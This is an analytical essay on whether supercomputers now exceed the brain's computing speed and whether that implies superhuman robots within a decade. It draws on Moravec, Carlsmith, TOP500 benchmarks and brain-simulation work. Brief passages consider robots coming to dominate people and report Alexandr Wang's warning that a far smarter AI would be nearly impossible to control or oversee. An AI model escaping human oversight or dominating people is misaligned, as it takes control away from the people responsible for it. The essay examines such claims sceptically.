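# Does Today's Computing Power Mean Superhuman Robots Within a Decade?

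## The argument from computing power to superhuman robots

The fastest supercomputers, which fill a hall and contain many thousands of processors, now do more arithmetic per second than most estimates attribute to the human brain. From this, some technologists infer that machines will soon match human thinking and that robots will surpass people in general within about ten years.

The argument predates today's computers. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, set out nearly all of it in his 1999 article *Rise of the Robots*. He estimated the brain's processing rate from the workings of the retina, and he called the growing power of mass-produced computers the best single reason for optimism about robots. He did not regard the mechanical body as the obstacle, since factory arms could already do manual work. He expected a freely moving machine with a human intellect by 2040,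 and he wrote that such robots, once educated, would outperform people "in any conceivable area of endeavor, intellectual or physical". As of 2026, that date is fourteen years away, so the ten-year claim is only somewhat bolder than his.

### Computation, training and general intelligence

Computer scientists measure the amount of computation in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is a single arithmetic step on numbers with a decimal point. They measure a machine's speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). A petaflop/s is 10^15 FLOP/s and an exaflop/s is 10^18. A computer that runs at one exaflop/s for a day (86,400 seconds) performs 8.64 × 10^22 FLOP.

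Older estimates use other units. Moravec counted millions of instructions per second (MIPS) and put the brain at 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second. An instruction is not quite the same as a FLOP, but the difference matters little because the estimates are so loose. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom put the requirement for human-level intelligence between 10^14 and 10^17 operations per second.

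Speed also differs from ability, and the difference depends on how developers make AI systems. A modern AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers that nobody writes by hand. Training finds those numbers from examples, and running the model means using them to do a job. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, described an early case. In 1992 a group at Carnegie Mellon demonstrated Sphinx II, a program that transcribes speech. To train it, the group put hundreds of hours of speech from thousands of volunteers through an automatic learning process. The finished program ran on a workstation and could transcribe any English speaker, within a vocabulary of several thousand words.

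Developers can train a model once and copy it as often as they like. Moravec expected robot makers to do the same, training on big computers at the factory and running the copies on modest processors in millions of robots. Training compute, the total FLOP used to produce a model, is therefore separate from the speed of the machine that runs it. Comparing a machine's speed with the brain's concerns only the running, and doesn't show whether anyone has trained a model worth running.

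General intelligence is the ability to do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can do, including unfamiliar ones. An AI system with that ability would be an artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Researchers set different thresholds for AGI. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks and colleagues require the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They judge that the AI systems of 2025 were narrower than such a person overall but far better at some specific tasks. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues require only roughly the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks.

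Neither standard requires a body. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has likewise defined AGI by the cognitive tasks that people can do. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that this definition seems to leave out physical tasks such as walking. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria for AI systems that act on their own, a 2023 review of nine definitions and case studies treated physical ability as an addition to generality, not a requirement for it. A system could therefore qualify as an AGI without being able to pick up a cup. Genewein and colleagues leave forecasts about general robotics out of their report.

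### The five steps

The inference from fast computers to superhuman robots has five steps:

1. Machines match the processing speed of the human brain.
2. Developers turn that speed into trained ability, up to general intelligence.
3. The ability includes planning, and carrying plans through, over long periods.
4. The same planning ability controls a body in the physical world.
5. A large population of such robots can outdo people, or dominate them.

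Step 1 needs a usable estimate of the brain's speed and a faster computer that people who build AI can get access to. Moravec noted in 1998 that the biggest machines of the day would go to physical simulations, since nobody would use a twenty-million-dollar machine to imitate one person "when millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". If computers are in fact much slower than the brain, the argument fails at this first step, though a program that needs less computation than the brain could still make up the difference.

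Turning speed into ability (step 2) takes a training method, suitable data and enough training compute. Without them, ability can lag behind speed for years. In a postscript added to his paper in October 2005, Bostrom noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations per second, passing Moravec's figure for the brain, yet no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. A defender of the argument could reply that Bostrom had allowed up to ten more years for researchers working on general AI to get access to such machines.

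Long-range planning (step 3) requires more than looking ahead. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, looked ahead fourteen half-moves on average, but chess has fixed rules and every piece is in view. A robot that builds a house has to keep working toward its goal for months despite failed deliveries and changes in the weather. If it can't, a person has to set and check each piece of the work, and so stays in charge.

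Controlling a body (step 4) requires senses, motors, hands and software that responds in time and keeps working correctly. Buyers of industrial mobile robots in the 1990s routinely rejected machines that worked flawlessly for a month and then wedged themselves in a corner or fell down the stairs. Moravec put the threshold for a saleable product at six months without such a failure. An AI system without such control would be only an adviser, which might design an excellent bridge but would still need people to build it.

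Step 5 depends on things that have little to do with any single robot's skill: factories to make robots in quantity, energy, repairs, and either human permission or the means to do without it. Robots could also outdo people without dominating them. Moravec imagined whole corporations with no human employees or investors, but with people still shaping the laws for those corporations and otherwise living like comfortable retirees. Bostrom allowed that people might come to see superintelligence as a threat to human supremacy and even human survival. Without this step, the argument leads only to very capable machinery inside human institutions.

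The full conclusion depends on all five steps, so doubts about them compound. If, for illustration, each step has an 80% chance of holding given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all five hold is 0.8^5, or about 33%. At 90% each, it is about 59%. The ten-year version is less likely still, because every step must hold before the deadline. A twenty-year delay at any step would make that version false, even if the step eventually held.

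This arithmetic is easy to misuse. A sceptic can make any forecast look less likely by splitting it into more steps, and engineers may find a route to superhuman robots that skips one of the steps. If one step fails, this argument no longer supports the conclusion, but the conclusion could still be true for some other reason. Weaker conclusions could also still hold. For example, robots might take over most warehouse work with only modest planning ability and no prospect of dominating anyone.

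### Three meanings of "superhuman robot"

A robot is usually called narrowly superhuman if it is better than the best people at one defined task under stated conditions. Tiangong Ultra, a Chinese humanoid (a robot of roughly human form), fits this definition in the 100 metres. NDTV's *Faster Than Usain Bolt, Chinese Robot's 100-Metre Sprint Beats Humanity's Best* reports that it ran the distance in 8.64 seconds, compared with Usain Bolt's 9.58.

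In a much more demanding sense, a superhuman robot is better than people at most physical work, such as nursing, roofing, cooking and repairs, in places that nobody has prepared for a machine. Records at separate tasks meet this standard only if together they cover that work. The strict form of the standard is being generally superhuman, which means being better than the best people at nearly all tasks of a given kind. Genewein and colleagues apply the same standard to intellectual work. They exclude AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, from superintelligence because each excels in a single domain.

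"Superhuman" can also mean able to prevail over people, which depends on more than skill. Robots that did every job better than people might still depend on people for electricity and spare parts. Large numbers of mediocre robots commanded by an army might also prevail over some people. Genewein and colleagues expect a superintelligence to beat large organizations of human experts at virtually everything, but they add that it would still be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent".

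Public arguments often move from a single feat to the question of who will prevail. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta Superintelligence Labs, made such an argument in November 2026, though about software rather than robots. According to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), he started from a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem that a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic had solved while working with its model Claude. Wang reasoned that AI research is much less intellectually demanding than that proof, so AI can soon automate its own research. He argued that progress in medicine, weapons and the economy might then be too fast for people to understand or oversee, and that a system a thousand times smarter than a human would be nearly impossible to control.

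The argument goes from one result in one field, achieved with a person taking part, to a conclusion about control of the world. It relies largely on the assumption that whatever people find less demanding than a great proof will also be easier for the machine. Moravec himself gives a reason to doubt that. He pictured human skills as a landscape that computers slowly flood. Arithmetic is in the lowlands, and chess and theorem-proving are in the foothills. Walking, hand-eye coordination and social interaction, which people find effortless, are on the peaks, which flood last.

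Wang acknowledged that AI still lacks "domain-specific knowledge, context, know-how" and said the path he described was not inevitable. His forecast may come true, but the proof alone does not establish it, just as a fast 100 metres does not show that people have lost control of anything.

### Who accepts the argument, and who does not

The argument appeals most to those who think growth in computing power sets the pace of AI. Moravec (1998) wrote in *Power and Presence* that "the arrival of intelligent machines is paced by the growth of computing power," and he supported this with the field's history. He estimated that from 1960 to 1990 the power available to individual AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS, which he rated as insect level, because budgets shrank as fast as computers got cheaper. After 1990 it doubled yearly, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and in those years machines began to read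 print, recognize speech and drive across the country. On this account, a shortage of hardware was the main reason AI had disappointed for so long.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made a similar argument in *Merging of Mind and Machine* (*Scientific American*, 2008). He expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain's processing power by around 2020, and machines to show the full range of human skills, including physical movement, within a quarter of a century. Bostrom took the hardware argument seriously but was not convinced of the date. In 2008 he explained that he had outlined a case for superintelligence by 2033 but, all things considered, thought there was less than a 50% probability of it arriving by then.

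Doubters disagree about where the argument fails, and some point to algorithms. In the 1998 peer commentary on the site of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the economist Robin Hanson objected to Moravec that if researchers' computers really set the pace of progress, giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest should speed it up greatly. Hanson later said in IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* that computers as capable as the brain were about a century off if engineers managed to emulate brains in software, and two to four centuries off if they did not. Moravec acknowledged in *Ripples and Puddles* that some AI practitioners thought the hardware was already sufficient and blamed unsolved conceptual problems. He found that plausible for reasoning but "preposterous" for sensing, given how much raw data eyes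 and ears deliver.

The modern form of the pacing view considers algorithms as well as hardware. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware, grows about tenfold a year. They write that the question of how compute translates into capabilities is "hard to answer".

Other doubters see data as an obstacle, and Moravec partly supported them when he wrote in the 1998 exchange that intuitive intelligence takes terabytes of accumulated knowledge as well as speed. Genewein and colleagues name a shortage of high-quality training data as a possible obstacle, but think developers may overcome it fairly smoothly with data that AI systems generate by acting in simulations and in the real world. Many roboticists consider the body the hard part. Popa (2026), in *A humanoid robot just beat Usain Bolt's 100m record*, reported that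 robot builders call sprinting the easy part of the problem. Laws, regulators and owners can also keep a capable machine out of a job or allow it to work only under supervision.

Moravec said that if his assumption was wrong, people would someday find particular animal or human skills that robots still lacked after they had enough computing power to match the whole brain. In 1999 he saw no evidence of a missing principle that would cause this. The 2008 reissue, Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots*, repeats the sentence unchanged. At that time, the largest supercomputers had already passed his figure for the brain, but a typical personal computer still fell short of it by a factor of at least 10,000.

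## Supercomputer speed compared with the brain

The argument's first step compares a computer's speed with a brain's. The computer's speed usually comes from the TOP500, a list of the most powerful supercomputers published every June and November. LineShine, a machine at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, China, leads the November 2026 edition with 2.198 exaflop/s (TOP500, 2026). The brain's speed is much harder to establish, and published estimates differ by many powers of ten.

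### What the headline figure measures

The TOP500 ranks machines by High Performance Linpack (HPL), a program that solves a very large set of linear equations in which nearly every unknown appears in every equation. To solve n equations for n unknowns, a computer stores about n² numbers and performs about ⅔n³ arithmetic steps. With a million unknowns, that is more than 600,000 steps per stored number, so the processors can do a lot of arithmetic on each block of numbers they fetch from memory before they need the next. LineShine reached about 80% of its theoretical peak this way, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026).

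Much scientific work suits supercomputers less well than Linpack does. When engineers simulate a bridge, they divide it into small cells, and each cell pushes only on its neighbours, so each equation contains only a few of the unknowns. A second benchmark, High Performance Conjugate Gradients (HPCG), imitates this kind of problem. Its arithmetic and memory traffic grow at the same rate, so the score depends strongly on memory bandwidth, the rate at which memory delivers data, as HPCG Benchmark's *HPCG, HPL, STREAMS* explains. LineShine leads this ranking too, but with only 22.00 petaflop/s, or 1.0% of its Linpack speed.

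The machine's specifications suggest that the other 99% is lost waiting for memory. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes LineShine as having 22,680 nodes with two processors each. A node can do 120.6 trillion operations per second at its peak, and its fastest memory delivers about 8 trillion bytes per second. A number in Linpack's format takes 8 bytes, so that memory can supply about 1 trillion numbers per second. If every operation needed one new number, the node would run at 0.8% of its peak. The fast memory is also small. Dongarra (2026) reports 32 gigabytes of it per processor, with another 256 gigabytes of slower memory outside the processor package.

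Other leading machines slow down about as much on HPCG. El Capitan, the American machine in second place, reaches just under 1% of its Linpack speed. Fugaku, an older Japanese machine, reaches 3.6%. It has only a fifth of LineShine's Linpack speed, but TOP500's *HPCG* (2026) gives it almost three-quarters of LineShine's HPCG score.

Speed also depends on numerical precision, so an advertised number of exaflops means little unless the seller also gives the precision. Linpack uses 64-bit numbers, which hold about sixteen decimal digits. AI programs mostly use 16 bits or fewer, and shorter numbers need less memory and smaller circuits, so a chip can process more of them per second. A third benchmark, HPL-MxP, does much of its work with short numbers and then corrects the answer to 64-bit accuracy. On this test El Capitan reaches 16.7 exaflop/s, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). LineShine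 reaches 7.92 exaflop/s, only 3.6 times its Linpack speed, because it has no chips specialized for low precision. SoftBank's CHIE-4, which uses Nvidia AI chips, ranks only 21st on Linpack with 0.135 exaflop/s, but it reaches 3.3 exaflop/s on HPL-MxP, 24.4 times its Linpack speed.

The data centres where companies train and run AI are mostly missing from the TOP500. Microsoft's Eagle, in seventh place, is the only machine in the top ten that belongs to a cloud-computing company. The list can rank only machines whose owners run the test and submit a result. Owners can skip any test, and the fifth-placed machine, JUPITER Booster in Germany, had no HPCG result in June. An AI company probably gains little by taking thousands of chips off paid work for a test in 64-bit arithmetic, which its own programs rarely need. A published result would also reveal to competitors how much hardware the company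 has. Because the list is partly voluntary, AI companies may well have more computing power than LineShine, the fastest machine on it.

### Moravec's estimate from the retina

The Linpack benchmark cannot be run on a brain. Moravec estimated that a person doing calculations performs less than one instruction per second. He therefore looked for a part of the nervous system whose job computers could already do, and chose the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye.

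The retina has about 100 million neurons, and a million nerve fibres carry its output to the brain. In Moravec's account, each fibre reports whether the light in one small patch of the image differs from its surroundings or has just changed. In other words, it detects an edge or a movement. The retina does this about ten times per second. Robot vision programs of the 1990s needed about 100 instructions for one such detection, so the retina's work comes to

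1,000,000 detections × 10 per second × 100 instructions = 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.

The brain has a volume of about 1,500 cubic centimetres, roughly 100,000 times that of the retina. If brain tissue does as much work per unit of volume as the retina, the whole brain needs 10^9 × 10^5 = 10^14 instructions per second.

Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue's special chips worked at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, 1/30 of that estimate, and Deep Blue played about as well as Garry Kasparov. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of 1/30. But nobody had measured that efficiency, and 1/300 would have sounded about as plausible, so the chess comparison adds little support.

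The multiplication by 100,000 is the weakest part of the derivation. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalls that his first estimate, from the early 1970s, was 10^12 operations per second. In the 1980s he scaled up from the retina by the number of neurons and got 10^13. He later scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 10^14. The change made sense, but it shows that choosing a different scaling measure can change the result tenfold without any new evidence about what the brain does.

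Moravec also had in mind efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons achieve together, not a simulation of each neuron in the brain. Divided among 100 billion neurons, his figure allows each one 1,000 instructions per second, which he thought was probably too little to simulate a real neuron.

### Carlsmith's four methods

The most thorough attempt to answer the question is Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, written for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization now called Coefficient Giving. Carlsmith, whose training is in philosophy, consulted more than 30 experts. He asks how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task the brain can, given the right software. A number that is enough could be much higher than the minimum. Counting the bricks in an old bridge shows how many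 are enough for a bridge, but a better design might use fewer.

Carlsmith puts most weight on the mechanistic method, which adds up the signals that brain cells send each other. A neuron sends a signal by firing, which produces a brief electrical pulse called a spike. The spike travels to synapses, the junctions with other neurons, and makes those neurons more or less likely to fire. The brain has about 10^11 neurons and between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses.

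The total depends heavily on how often neurons fire. Several earlier estimates assumed about 100 spikes per second, but Carlsmith uses 0.1 to 1, mainly because spikes use energy. He cites a calculation that an average of 1.8 spikes per second would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. At his rates, 10^13 to 10^15 spikes reach synapses each second.

In the simplest model, a spike adds one number, the strength of the synapse, to the electrical state of the receiving neuron. That is one FLOP. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP per spike in case the real process is more complicated, which gives

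10^13 to 10^15 spikes at synapses per second × 1 to 100 FLOP = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

Carlsmith also allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for determining whether the receiving neuron fires, which for 10^11 neurons again comes to 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He thinks learning, which mostly consists of changes in the strength of synapses, plausibly fits within the same range, though he calls it a significant source of uncertainty.

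The functional method, which Moravec used, takes a part of the brain that computers can imitate and scales up to the whole. In a shorter companion piece, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith (2020) points out that the retina does much more than detect edges and motion, including anticipating movement and adapting to different lighting. Newer programs that predict the retina's output more fully use about 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. The brain is between 10^3 and 10^6 times the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Moravec's retina figure then gives 10^12 to 10^15 FLOP/s for the whole brain, and the newer programs give 10^16 to 10^20. Carlsmith treats the higher numbers as only weak evidence, since those programs may use far more arithmetic than the task requires.

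Carlsmith tried the same method on vision. A program that can sort photographs into a thousand categories needs about 10^9 FLOP per image, or 10^10 FLOP/s for the ten images per second that people can recognize. If this task uses 1% of the visual cortex, and so 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain, and matching human performance would take 100 times more computation, the estimate for the whole brain is 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. Other assumptions give estimates from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, and Carlsmith describes the assumptions as "very made-up".

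The limit method is based on Landauer's principle in physics, under which erasing one bit of information requires a minimum amount of energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and an ideal computer with that much power could perform at most about 7 × 10^21 ordinary FLOP/s. This would be a firm upper limit if the brain's operations were like FLOP, but they may not be, and in theory a machine can do complicated computations while erasing very few bits. Several of the experts were still confident that the computing power needed to match the brain is far below this limit.

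Carlsmith briefly reports, without checking, two estimates based on the communication method, which compares how fast brains and computers move information. AI Impacts, a research group, estimated the brain's communication speed and multiplied it by the ratio of arithmetic to communication in eight leading supercomputers, which gave 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. The researcher Paul Christiano made a looser comparison with a single Nvidia V100 chip, which suggested 10^14 FLOP/s or less.

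He concludes from all this that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and that there is less than a 10% chance that the task needs more than 10^21 FLOP/s. He stresses that experts disagree and that he is not a neuroscientist. He also says that his way of finding experts may have favoured people who expect low requirements. Still, his range is the best available starting point, because he shows where each factor comes from and anyone who disputes one can recalculate.

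Most later work has borrowed his estimate instead of testing it. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026), which tries to count how many artificial minds computers could support, defers to his 10^15 but adds that brains are noisy and work on very different principles from computers. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, also starts from 10^15 but raises it to about 3 × 10^16 FLOP/s on the grounds that the brain is unusually efficient. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10^16 and says the question of how much computation a brain does "has no canonical answer". The similar numbers in these papers therefore do not independently confirm his estimate.

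*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives a higher estimate of 86 petaflop/s to 1.72 exaflop/s, and 6.24 exaflop/s by a second method. The first range follows from 86 billion neurons each doing 1,000 to 10,000 operations, 1,000 to 2,000 times per second. This firing rate is the maximum for a neuron, and at least a thousand times the average that Carlsmith considers realistic. At one spike per second, the same calculation gives about 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether to use neurons' maximum or typical firing rate.

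### Computation inside neurons and chemical signals

A neuron may do more than add up its inputs. It receives most of them through dendrites, branches that can combine signals in complicated ways before they reach the cell body. Beniaguev and colleagues built a deep neural network to imitate a single neuron, and Carlsmith calculates that modelling a whole brain this way could require about 10^21 FLOP/s, more than 400 times LineShine's speed.

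Carlsmith replies that only a cell's outgoing signals matter to the rest of the brain, so a model can ignore nearly everything inside the cell as long as it sends the right signals at the right times. The fact that one model takes a lot of computation doesn't prove that every model must. His upper allowance of a million FLOP/s per neuron covers some computation in dendrites. It would also be enough to run a standard model of the electric currents through the cell's membrane, which he expects many computational neuroscientists to consider more detailed than necessary. This argument reasonably supports 10^17 FLOP/s as a generous estimate. It supports 10^15 FLOP/s less strongly, because no one has shown that simple model neurons are enough to do what people do.

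Chemical signals raise a similar problem. Besides the fast signals at synapses, the brain uses substances called neuromodulators, which spread through the surrounding tissue and alter the behaviour of many cells at once. Glial cells, which are about as numerous as neurons, may also process information. Carlsmith agrees that these mechanisms may be important but doubts that they need much arithmetic, since they tend to be slower, less precise in space or less common than spikes. In an invented example, a model that tracked the chemistry around each of 10^11 neurons, with ten updates per second at 100 FLOP each, would need 10^14 FLOP/s, only a tenth of a 10^15 FLOP/s budget.

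Nobody can yet settle this by experiment. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calls the question of which biological details a faithful copy needs central and unresolved, and notes that most models still leave out neuromodulation. Better recordings may not be enough. Carlsmith describes an experiment by Jonas and Kording, who applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated 6502, a simple microprocessor. They could observe and change every part of it, but the methods still failed to give a meaningful account of how it processed information.

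An expert's answer depends a lot on where they put the burden of proof. Some start with simple models that have had some success and ask for evidence that more detail is necessary, while others start with the full complexity of the cell and ask for evidence before leaving anything out. Carlsmith is in the first group, so his estimate can be no more reliable than that starting point.

### Memory, communication and simulated brains

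The objection about memory and communication concerns the computer more than the brain. Carlsmith assumes that memory and connections are good enough to keep all the arithmetic units busy, so he warns that his figures can't be used to determine which actual computers would suffice. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that memory capacity and the connections between processors, rather than processing power, are now the main hardware obstacles to simulating a mammal's brain.

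Feng and colleagues tested LineShine directly in 2026 by simulating a network the size of the human brain's, with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. They used brain scans to decide how many neurons belong in each small block of tissue and how strongly the blocks connect. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, slowly loses charge and fires when it reaches a threshold. The simulation ran on 18,432 nodes at 24.44 petaflop/s, about 1.1% of those nodes' peak speed. That is very close to LineShine's HPCG score, and for a similar reason. The program spends little of its time on arithmetic and much of it looking up scattered data.

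Communication between nodes was part of the problem. Each spike produces a message for many destinations, averaging 357 bytes, but the network works best with packets of several thousand bytes. Sent one at a time, these messages would use only about 4% of a link's capacity. Feng and colleagues bundled them. Because real nerve signals take time to arrive, the messages could also travel while the processors did other work.

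Feng and colleagues saved memory by not storing the synapses. The program draws each neuron's connections at random from a fixed starting number, so it can recreate the same connections whenever that neuron fires. In a test on a small part of the brain, this method and a more compact index together cut memory use to 21.8% of the original. The method works only because the synapses never change. A network that learned would have to store the current strength of every synapse. The team left learning out because biologists don't know enough about it to set the values for a whole brain.

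The simulation is impressive engineering, but it provides little evidence about intelligence because it imitates the activity of a resting brain, healthy or epileptic, and performs no task. Feng and colleagues report about 2,900 seconds of computing in their scaling tests but not how many seconds of brain activity they simulated, so the result does not show that LineShine can keep pace with a living brain.

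Simulating more realistic neurons takes much more computation. In 2025 another group simulated the whole cortex of a mouse on Fugaku, with 9 million detailed neurons, at an estimated 7.31 petaflop/s. That is about 800 million FLOP per neuron for each second of computing, compared with about 280,000 in the human-sized simulation. The comparison is rough because the two programs may have covered different amounts of brain time per second. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) reports that simulating ten minutes of detailed activity in one region of a rat's cortex takes about six days on large clusters with 120 processors, roughly 860 times as long as the same activity takes in the rat.

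A good reply to the objection about memory is that an artificial intelligence need not work like a simulated brain. Running today's AI models consists largely of multiplying dense tables of numbers, which resembles Linpack more than HPCG. LineShine's fast memory is also large enough. It holds about 1.5 × 10^15 bytes, while the brain stores 10^14 to 10^15 bytes if each synapse takes one byte. That memory could deliver 10^15 bytes about 180 times per second if read in order. Simulating spikes requires reading data in no convenient order, but a designer who doesn't have to imitate spikes can arrange the data to suit the machine. This helps only to the extent that orderly arithmetic can reproduce brain-like abilities, and nobody knows whether it can reproduce all of them.

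### How many brains is LineShine?

Dividing LineShine's two scores by three values from Carlsmith's range gives the following numbers of "brains":

| Assumed speed of one brain | By Linpack (2.198 × 10^18 FLOP/s) | By HPCG (2.200 × 10^16 FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 FLOP/s | 220,000 | 2,200 |
| 10^15 FLOP/s | 2,200 | 22 |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | 22 | 0.22 |

Published figures can support either the claim that a supercomputer equals 220,000 brains or the claim that it falls short of one. The largest estimate is a million times the smallest. The choice of benchmark accounts for a factor of 100 and uncertainty about the brain for a factor of 10,000, so a faster machine would do little to settle the comparison.

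Which column to use depends on the software. HPCG is the better guide for a program that copies the brain's scattered signals, as the simulation on LineShine suggests. Linpack is closer for a program built from dense arithmetic, though it may demand more precision than necessary. Carlsmith guesses that 8 bits are enough for a signal at a synapse, while Linpack requires 64. With LineShine's mixed-precision score of 7.92 exaflop/s and a brain at 10^15 flop/s, the ratio of machine to brain rises from 2,200 to about 7,900.

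Five of the six entries are above one, and the exception requires both the highest brain figure in the range and the least favourable benchmark. The fastest supercomputers have therefore more likely than not passed the brain in arithmetic speed, so the first step of the argument is fairly well supported, though not certain. If detailed neuron models are necessary and matching the brain takes 10^21 FLOP/s, LineShine has about 1/450 of the required speed by Linpack and far less by HPCG.

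These numbers measure computing speed, so *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* treats the brain-equivalent as a unit of measurement and does not claim that one brain-equivalent of computing would reproduce a human mind. The comparison also leaves out energy. LineShine draws about 42.2 megawatts, as much as two million brains at 20 watts each, and a machine like it will not fit inside a robot.

### What has happened since machines passed the brain

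If raw speed were enough, a machine should have matched the human mind by now. In 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers into a machine that passed 10^13 operations per second and cost about six million dollars, as Moravec recalled that year. That was enough to match the brain by his 1980s estimate, though by 2004 he had raised the estimate tenfold, to 10^14. In 2008 IBM's Roadrunner, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, became the first machine to pass 10^15 FLOP/s on Linpack. About ten years earlier, Moravec had predicted that the supercomputers of that time would be more than powerful enough to match a human mind, and by his 10^14 estimate he was right. By 2020 Fugaku had reached about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, above the top of Carlsmith's range for the brain.

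No machine with general human ability appeared after Blue Gene/L in 2005 or after Roadrunner. Eighteen years after Roadrunner, LineShine is about 2,000 times faster, but the best-known attempt at a human-sized brain on it is a network that cannot learn.

Defenders of the hardware argument can again point to AI researchers' lack of access to such machines. Roadrunner's usable speed may also have been far below its Linpack score. If it lost as much speed as LineShine does on memory-bound work, it delivered only about 10^13 FLOP/s, the bottom of the range. Or matching the brain may take more than 10^17 FLOP/s. Each of these could be true, and together they are good reasons not to treat 2008 as a proper test. But they also imply that the headline speed of the fastest computer is a poor guide to when intelligent machines will arrive, though many people use it as one.

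The small worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is a cleaner test. It has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. At the top of Carlsmith's allowance, a million FLOP/s per neuron, they would need about 3 × 10^8 FLOP/s. A single V100 chip, which cost about $10,000 in 2020, can do up to 10^14 FLOP/s, over 300,000 times as much. Cost and access to supercomputers were not obstacles, yet Carlsmith reported in 2020 that nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations.

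Models of the worm with simulated bodies have since reproduced specific behaviours, and models of the fruit fly's whole brain have reproduced the known activity of some of its circuits, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. They consider the shortage of data a more fundamental problem than the limits of the hardware. A map of connections does not show how strong each one is or how the cells respond to chemicals, and scientists very rarely have both a map and recordings of activity from the same animal. In the worm's case, a computer can have hundreds of thousands of times the necessary speed and still lack the right program. AI developers do without the missing biological data by training their programs on examples, which also takes large amounts of computing and data.

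## From computing power to trained ability

A fast computer has no abilities until somebody writes a program for it or trains a model on it. How much this matters to a forecast depends on how long people take to find the right program once they have the hardware. Robin Hanson pressed Moravec on this point in their March 1998 exchange.

### Hanson's question to Moravec

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, Hanson (1998) asked whether the pace of AI depends on the typical researcher's computer or on the best one anyone in the field can use. If it depends on the typical computer, he suggested, the field should fire most researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest. If it depends on the best one, Moravec had to show that nobody in AI had a fast computer between 1960 and 1990, when he said the field had stood still. Hanson believed that some AI researchers had used Connection Machines,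 computers built from thousands of small processors.

Moravec answered that AI's whole budget over several decades would not have bought one serious supercomputer, and that government laboratories used most of the existing ones to design nuclear weapons or break codes. He had also tried a Connection Machine in 1992, with a program that built maps for a robot. He fitted the program onto the machine's 4,096 processors in half a dozen ways, but they exchanged data so slowly that he never got more than about 40 MIPS out of them, compared with 20 from the workstation on his desk.

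Moravec then drew up a small cost model. It assumes that a researcher costs $100,000 a year, as does a 100-MIPS workstation, that human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, and that the price of computing halves every year. If 1,000 researchers have one workstation each, their machines become fast enough in year 20. If the funder fires seven-eighths of them and spends the savings on computers, that happens in year 17. With only ten researchers left, each using a $10 million machine, it happens in year 14. Moravec doubted that ten people could make all the necessary discoveries by then, since many discoveries depend on luck, "and luck depends on having enough lottery tickets".

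Hanson noticed that this model gives a date for the hardware but assumes the discoveries will be ready on time. He asked for a production function, an equation relating the rate of successful trials to the number of researchers and the speed of their machines. Moravec did not have one. He conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers got 100 trillion operations per second overnight. That was his estimate of the whole brain's computing power, so he was conceding that a machine as fast as a brain would not produce AI by itself. He still held that computing power set the pace of progress under 1998 conditions.

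Hanson's other objection was about knowledge. Progress had followed hardware in chess, speech and image recognition, but many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they looked limited by processing speed. They worked on problems that seemed to depend more on how much a program knew. Moravec hoped that a commercial robot industry would pay for the experiments and data gathering that this required. Instead, developers found that they could use computation to give models knowledge, by training them on enormous amounts of text. Moravec was more right than his critics on this point, though for a reason he had not given.

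### Why training costs so much

Developers train a model when nobody can write exact instructions for the job. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy at the time, gives the example of telling a dog from a cat. A neural network can learn to do this from a million labelled photographs. After each one, the training program adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers inside it, to make the right answer a little more likely.

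Each adjustment takes arithmetic. A larger network needs more arithmetic per example and also more examples, so the total grows faster than the network does. In the method Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy used for her forecast, a model that does ten times as much computation per second of thinking takes about a hundred times as much computation to train.

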